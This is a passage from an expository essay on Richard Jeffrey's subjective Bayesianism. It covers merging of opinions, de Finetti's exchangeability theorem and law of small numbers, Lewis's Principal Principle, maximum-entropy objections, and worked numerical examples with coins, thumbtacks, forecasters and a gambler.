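The last two columns show that people can agree about something without being certain of it. Both people end with a credence of about 0.75 that the next toss will land heads. Stewart and Ojea Quintana (2017), in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, point out that Blackwell and Dubins's result doesn't require certainty in general. They also note John Maynard Keynes's doubts about how much the long run should concern us. The theorem doesn't limit how long agreement can take, and a second person who started at one in a billion would need many more tosses.

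The condition about zeros is stronger than it looks. If the second person had given no credence to a coin that favours heads, they would have given heads a probability of 0.25 forever. But the same failure can occur between people who both think that any finite series of tosses is possible. Suppose one is certain that the chance of heads is 0.75 and the other that it is 0.70. Each gives a probability of 0 to the long-run frequency that the other expects, and no number of tosses will make them agree.

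Huttegger's (2015) *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to Jeffrey conditioning when the inputs are new probabilities for the cells of a partition. When the inputs are Bayes factors, which Huttegger calls "soft" shifts, agreement doesn't generally follow.

Suppose the curator is 0.90 confident that a second painting is genuine, and a colleague is 0.10 confident. If an examination leads them both to adopt a credence of 0.80, they agree about the painting at once. They may still differ about what follows if it is genuine, such as whether the museum will buy it, but further inputs on finer partitions can narrow those differences too. Part of this agreement arises because inputs of this form replace their priors on the cells.

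If the look instead has the same Bayes factor for both, it multiplies their odds equally. The curator's odds begin at 9 to 1 and the colleague's at 1 to 9, so hers are 81 times his and remain so however often they look together. If the looks keep providing fresh evidence that the painting is genuine, both credences approach 1 and the gap between them shrinks toward zero. But people usually learn less from each further look at the same painting. Suppose the first look has a Bayes factor of 2 and each later one has the square root of the factor before it, giving factors of about 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on. The product of these factors never exceeds 4, however many looks they take. The curator's credence approaches 36/37, or about 0.97, and the colleague's approaches 4/13, or about 0.31.

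## Can any coherent opinion count as reasonable?

The curator and her colleague can keep looking at the same painting and end up 0.97 and 0.31 confident that it is genuine, without either being incoherent. A critic may conclude that subjective Bayesians accept any opinion, however weird, as long as it is coherent. Jeffrey thought this was an easy mistake to make, and answered it by comparing opinions to clothes. No law forbids chain mail on city buses, but this "has not filled them with clanking multitudes", because people wear what they find comfortable and suited to the occasion.

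Jeffrey thought that people cannot adopt opinions on a whim, even if they want to. In his view, they mostly judge as they do because it would be unthinkable not to, and when they can easily imagine having no opinion about something, they usually don't form one.

This explains why subjectivism doesn't lead to chaos, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the occasional person who does wear chain mail on the bus.

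### Better and worse judgments

The first of Zynda's two challenges was that probabilities can't be subjective if some judgments of them are better than others. The reply is that a judgment can be subjective and still be good or bad. A doctor's diagnosis is the doctor's own judgment, and another competent doctor may disagree, but it can still be careful or careless. Jeffrey (2004), in *Updating on Statistics*, a chapter of his last book, wrote that a subjective probability is what a person's judgment should be, given their information and their sense of what other people know, though others need not share it. It is not "fetched out of the sky on a whim". He compared finding a probability that fits one's state of mind to trying on shoes, and held that there is "no overarching algorithm" for it.

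If judging is a skill, some people should be better at it, and their records can show this. Suppose two forecasters announce a probability of rain every morning for 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. One says 0.7 every day. The other says 0.9 on fifty days, 45 of which are wet, and 0.5 on the other fifty, 25 of which are wet. Both forecasters' probabilities match the frequencies, but the second has a lower average squared error, 0.17 compared with 0.21. The second could also have made money from the first by buying a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at the first's price of $0.70, on each of the fifty "0.9" days. The tickets would have cost $35 and paid $45.

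Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, discusses Jeffreys's law (named after Harold Jeffreys, not Richard Jeffrey), the principle that two successful forecasters must issue forecasts close to each other. The two weather forecasters differ by 0.2 every day, and the first has failed a test that the second passed. Vovk takes the law to support the idea of objective probabilities. Jeffrey doesn't need objective probabilities to compare the forecasters, because the comparison uses only their forecasts and whether it rained. But records take time to build up, and they are little help with a question that comes up only once.

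### Six out of ten

Frequencies can also constrain an opinion before anyone checks its accuracy, as when 6 ups in 20 tosses of a thumbtack fixed a credence of 0.3 for the next toss. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil that six of her ten quiz answers are right, but not which six. If the pupil thinks each answer is equally likely to be right, coherence requires her to have a credence of 0.6 in each.

This is a case of what Jeffrey called de Finetti's *law of small numbers*, which says that the number of truths a person expects among some propositions equals the sum of their credences in them. Each proposition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the expected count for a proposition A is 1 × p(A) + 0 × (1 − p(A)) = p(A). Expectations add, so the expected total is the sum of the credences. The pupil is certain that the total is 6, so her ten credences add up to 6, and if they are equal,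 each is 0.6.

The law doesn't require the propositions to be independent or the total to be certain. If the pupil half-heard the teacher and has credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 that five, six and seven answers are right, the expected total is 5.9 and her credence in each answer should be 0.59. Her earlier credences don't matter. A pupil who had been 0.8 confident of every answer and one who had been 0.5 confident should both be 0.6 confident after learning that six are right.

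But the judgment that the answers are equally likely is essential. If a pupil is 0.95 confident of each of four answers, those credences add up to 3.8 of the required 6, so the other six must add up to 2.2, or about 0.37 each if they are equal. The teacher's news fixes the average at 0.6 for every coherent pupil, but each pupil has to judge how to distribute the total among the answers.

In *Updating on Statistics*, Jeffrey called the influence of statistics on opinion "the truth in frequentism", but added that this influence depends on features of a person's own judgment.

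### De Finetti's theorem

The law of small numbers applies to people with few prior opinions. De Finetti's other account of learning from frequencies starts with someone who already has credences about a whole series of tosses and conditionalizes on the results. Their credences must be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results makes no difference.

De Finetti proved that if such credences cover an endless series, there is exactly one way to spread a total weight of 1 over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 so that, for every sequence of h ups and t downs,

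p(sequence) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t μ(dθ),

where μ is the weighting. The expression θ^h (1 − θ)^t is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and each has a probability θ of landing point up. So a person with exchangeable credences makes exactly the same predictions as someone who thinks the tack has a fixed but unknown chance of landing point up. They needn't believe in any such chance.

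Schwarz (2025) sketches a short proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*. In the proof, the tosses in question are the start of a much longer series of N tosses, and we first assume that we know what share of the N land point up. Exchangeability makes every order of those results equally likely, so predicting the first few tosses is like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If half the balls are white, the probability that the first two are both white is 0.222 with 10 balls, 0.2475 with 100 and 0.24975 with 1,000, approaching the 0.25 of independent draws. As N grows, the person's credences about the share of ups approach the weighting μ.

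Suppose a person spreads the weight evenly over all values of θ. Their credence that the first n tosses all land point up is then 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one toss and 1/3 for two. After seeing one up, their credence in another is therefore (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. After h ups in n tosses, their credence that the next toss lands point up is (h + 1)/(n + 2), as if they had already seen one up and one down before the first toss. Other weightings correspond to other imaginary records, and the table shows what four people would expect of the next toss.

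| Starting opinion | Before any tosses | After 7 ups in 10 | After 70 in 100 | After 700 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if from 1 up and 1 down | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| As if from 1 up and 9 downs | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| As if from 50 ups and 50 downs | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All the weight on θ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three people approach the observed frequency at different speeds. Anyone who gives some weight to every interval around 0.7 will eventually approach it too if the frequency stays there. The fourth person never learns, because they rule out every value except 0.5.

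Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, objects that subjectivism doesn't require anyone to have exchangeable credences. Williamson also points out that a single event can belong to several series with different frequencies. Suppose one in ten young drivers has an accident each year, but only one in a hundred tractor drivers does. A person's credence that a young tractor driver will have an accident can't match both frequencies, so they have to judge which series, if either, the driver belongs with.

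Judging tosses exchangeable can also be a mistake. In an example of Schwarz's, here with tacks in place of coins, sixteen tosses alternate perfectly between up and down, ending with a down. A person who spread the weight evenly would have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss lands point up, as they would after eight ups and eight downs in any other order. Most people would expect an up. They could use a weaker symmetry, which Jeffrey also discussed, where the order matters only through how often each result comes after an up and how often it comes after a down. An up has followed a down seven times out of seven, so if they start with an even weighting for what follows a down, their credence that the next toss lands up is 8/9.

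Schwarz doubts that ideal rationality requires even weaker symmetries of this kind, and suggests that people have them because their minds are limited. Fifty tosses have more than a quadrillion possible sequences, and nobody could store a separate credence for each, whereas the first three people in the table need to remember only two numbers.

### Does credence need chance?

David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, was also a subjectivist about credence but thought that subjectivists should believe in objective chance as well. A tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anybody thinks. Lewis connected the two with his *Principal Principle*. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, X the proposition that the chance of A at some time is x, and E any evidence that is "admissible" at that time and compatible with X. Then

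C(A | X and E) = x.

Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Suppose someone is sure that a coin about to be tossed has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and then learns that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. If they remain sure about the chance, Lewis says, their credence in heads should stay at 0.5. But if a reliable witness reports after the toss that the coin landed heads, that report is inadmissible, and their credence should be close to 1.

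Someone unsure of the chance of an event should set their credence in it to the average of the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, a person has a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 0.22 that it is 35 per cent, and 0.51 that it is 80 per cent. Their credence in heads should be 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62.

De Finetti's theorem involves the same kind of average. Lewis treats the three figures as hypotheses about the coin, whereas for de Finetti the weights only describe a person's credences about tosses. Jeffrey explained that an uncompromising subjectivist can drop the hypotheses, which de Finetti found unintelligible, and adopt the average as their opinion. Jeffrey's last book is less strict. He wrote there that after seeing 6 ups in 20 tosses of similar tacks, you might take the chance of an up to be about 30 per cent, and "whether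 or not you do that" you might well adopt 0.3 as your probability for the next toss. His papers include a late draft called *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Chance*, a reversal of Lewis's title, "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance".

Lewis borrowed from Jeffrey to explain what chance is. *The Logic of Decision* describes how to "objectify" a credence by conditionalizing it on whichever cell of a partition is true, even if the person doesn't know which one is. In the example of the two urns, a person's credence in drawing a black ball was 7/12. If the ball is going to come from urn 1, their objectified credence is 3/4, whatever they believe about the urn. Lewis gets chances by applying the same procedure to any reasonable credences, with a partition whose cells specify the whole history of the world so far and how chances depend on history.

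Schwarz gives an argument for each side. The argument for de Finetti's side is that if chance is a basic feature of the physical world, it is hard to explain why outcomes are evidence about it. God could set a coin's chance of heads with a dial and then choose the outcome of every toss separately, and almost any setting would be compatible with any outcomes. De Finetti's account avoids this problem because it takes a credence about chance to be a pattern in credences about outcomes, and the match between the two follows from his theorem.

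On the other hand, a strict follower of de Finetti can't say that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds. Schwarz therefore rejects the claim of Diaconis and Skyrms that "nothing is lost" by giving up objective chance. He imagines two scientists, one whose textbook gives the half-life as 42 seconds and one whose textbook gives it as 42 years, who each think the other is wrong. He would extend de Finetti's account so that people can have true or false beliefs about chance, and he would call it irrational to hold the very strange priors needed to keep believing in 42 years.

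Jeffrey can't use that last step, but this matters less than the example suggests. The first scientist expects about half of any sample to decay within 42 seconds, and the second expects hardly any of it to, so one of them will be very surprised when they watch a sample. Lewis doesn't have a formal test for strange priors either. His principle applies only to "reasonable" initial credences, and he wrote that we distinguish these from unreasonable ones "even if we cannot analyze" the distinction.

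### Calibration and even-handedness

Williamson distinguishes three positions on which credences are reasonable. Strict subjectivists require only coherence, so they allow someone to have a credence of 0 that a symmetrical coin will land heads, even if it has landed heads about half the time. Supporters of "empirically based" subjective probability also require credences to fit what the person knows about frequencies and symmetries. Objective Bayesians add that credences should otherwise be as non-committal as possible.

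The requirement to fit the evidence is a form of *calibration*. Suppose a penny is symmetrical, which suggests 0.5 for heads, but it has landed heads 47 times in 100 tosses, and the mint estimates the frequency for its pennies at 0.45. Williamson holds that a person's credence should be from 0.45 to 0.5. This rules out 0.9 directly, whereas Jeffrey would have to ask whether the person judges the next toss to be like the others. If so, the law of small numbers has much the same effect as calibration. But Jeffrey doesn't condemn a coherent person who says that the next toss is special.

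The demand to be non-committal, or *even-handed*, goes further. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that, of all the credences that fit the evidence, a person should adopt those with the greatest *entropy*, the sum of −p(w) log p(w) over all the worlds w. Entropy is greatest when credence is spread as evenly as the evidence allows. In the earlier example of someone with credences of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B, coherence allows any credence from 0.1 to 0.3 in "A and B". The entropy is 0.80 at 0.1 and 1.03 at 0.3. Jaynes's rule selects 0.24, where the entropy reaches its maximum of 1.11 and A and B are independent.

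Williamson accepts that the evidence can't be the reason to choose 0.24, since every value in the interval fits it equally well. He thinks the best reason for the rule is caution. If a patient's symptoms could mean either meningitis or flu, and nothing indicates which is more common, a doctor who gave meningitis a credence of 0 would ignore it, which would be very dangerous. But that only justifies avoiding 0, not choosing 1/2. If needless treatment does one unit of harm and untreated meningitis does a thousand, those harms already account for the danger, and the doctor should treat the patient whenever the credence in meningitis is above about 0.001.

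Williamson also argues that the rule is efficient, because finding out people's actual credences takes a lot of time. This efficiency helps when somebody needs a number quickly. But where the evidence gives no guidance, Jeffrey allows a person to have no credence. Someone who expects to learn a frequency tomorrow, and has nothing to decide today, can wait until then to form one.

### Even-handed between which cases?

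Even-handedness also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Jeffrey asked his readers for the probability that an ordinary coin lands heads twice in two tosses. The answer could be 1/3, if the possibilities are two heads, one head and no heads, or 1/4, if they are the four possible sequences of heads and tails. The table shows how the two answers apply to any pair of tosses.

| Treated as equally likely | Two heads | One head | No heads | Second toss heads, given first heads |
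|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four sequences | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The three numbers of heads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Jeffrey thought 1/4 makes more sense for an ordinary coin. For a tack of unknown shape, the second row is more sensible, and it is what de Finetti's theorem gives someone who spreads the weight evenly over θ. Both rows are even-handed, but only a person who starts from the second learns from the first toss. Someone who treats all sequences as equally likely never learns anything from a record, however long. Williamson discusses this objection with an example in which observing a million black ravens leaves the credence that the next is black at 1/2. He replies that this ignores the knowledge that they are all ravens, but acknowledges that much work remains to be done on how to include such knowledge.

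Refining the description can change the answer even when there is only one object. Suppose someone knows nothing about a book and considers only whether it is colourful. The rule gives "not colourful" a credence of 1/2. Someone who instead considers whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green has eight combinations, and gives 1/8 to the book being none of these. If "colourful" means having at least one of those colours, the two people have the same evidence but different credences in the same proposition. Williamson reports a proposed solution in which one person uses all four words and knows the definition connecting them. Williamson gives the resulting credence as 1/2, but the definition leaves the same eight combinations, and spreading credence evenly over those gives 1/8 again.

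Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller showed that this problem extends beyond entropy. Under modest conditions, any rule that goes beyond fitting the evidence will sometimes give different results to people who use different languages. Williamson accepts this and argues that a language contains knowledge. People with dozens of words for snow probably live where there is a lot of it. A physicist counts three possible arrangements of two particles in two states if the particles are indistinguishable bosons, and four if they are distinguishable classical particles.

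This is plausible, but it concedes most of Jeffrey's point. He wrote that some ways of dividing up the possibilities seem more natural than others because of "the probability judgments we bring with us". If the right language for a problem depends on what a person knows about snow or particles, someone must judge whether a language suits the problem before applying the rule. Objective Bayesians can still say that people who share their evidence and their language should agree, a stronger demand than any Jeffrey makes.

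### Does the theory give any guidance?

Zynda's other challenge is that a decision theory based on subjective probabilities has no normative force. Jeffrey's theory recommends the option with the highest expected value by a person's own credences and desires. Hájek says that criticizing someone who would rather destroy the world than scratch their finger is outside the theory's scope. If any coherent opinions and desires are acceptable, people can seemingly justify any choice by adjusting them.

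Suppose a homeowner has a credence of 0.10 that a flood will destroy her $200,000 house this year. She values money in proportion to its amount, but refuses to pay $5,000 for full insurance. Her expected loss without insurance is $20,000, so to be consistent she must change her credence, her attitude to money or her decision. Lowering her credence to 0.02 would work, but she can't do that at will. If the river and the town's flood records make 0.02 unthinkable for her, and she really does value money that way, she has to buy the insurance. On Jeffrey's view, the theory can guide her because she already has opinions that she can't change as she likes, though it would offer little guidance to someone with no opinions.

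### The gambler's thumbtack

Some people find strange opinions natural. Imagine a gambler who is certain that exactly 50 of the next 100 tosses of a thumbtack will land point up, and who considers every order equally likely. After 40 ups in the first 50 tosses, the gambler is certain that only 10 of the other 50 will be ups, so their credence in an up on the next toss is 0.2. Someone who had started with a uniform prior over the long-run proportion of ups would have a credence of 0.79. The gambler's credences are coherent, and they are exchangeable over the 100 tosses. De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply, because these credences cannot be extended to an infinite series of tosses and remain exchangeable.

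Jeffrey could show the gambler what else this opinion implies. If the fiftieth up comes on the sixtieth toss, the gambler must be willing to bet everything they own, to win a penny, that none of the remaining forty tosses lands up. He could also ask about earlier series of 100 tosses with similar tacks. Suppose only 3 of 200 such series had exactly 50 ups. If the gambler thinks this series is no more likely than the others to have exactly 50, then by the law of small numbers their credence in that result must be 0.015. If the gambler also says that earlier results make no difference to later ones, their opinions contradict each other.

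A gambler can reply that this series is special, that tacks have memories, and that the bet is a good one. Jeffrey has no formal objection to this. Objective Bayesians do, but with every sequence equally likely, their rule gives a probability of 0.5 that the next toss lands up. By that standard, anyone who has learned from the 40 ups is also unreasonable. Lewis's principle applies only if the gambler has suitable beliefs about the tack's chances.

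Jeffrey could still call the gambler unreasonable. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* he wrote that reasonableness "is assessed by us, the inquirers". The inquirers can dismiss what none of them is inclined to believe, but where two of them really disagree, both opinions count as reasonable. He thought that people's opinions were too different for them to work together less often in real inquiry than romantics suppose. This describes fairly well how a group of scientists decides which hypotheses to take seriously, but it makes the standard depend on who belongs to the group. A club of like-minded gamblers would count one another as reasonable and dismiss everyone else. They would be in trouble only when they got a fifty-first up, because they had given it a credence of 0 and neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule could lead them to a new opinion.
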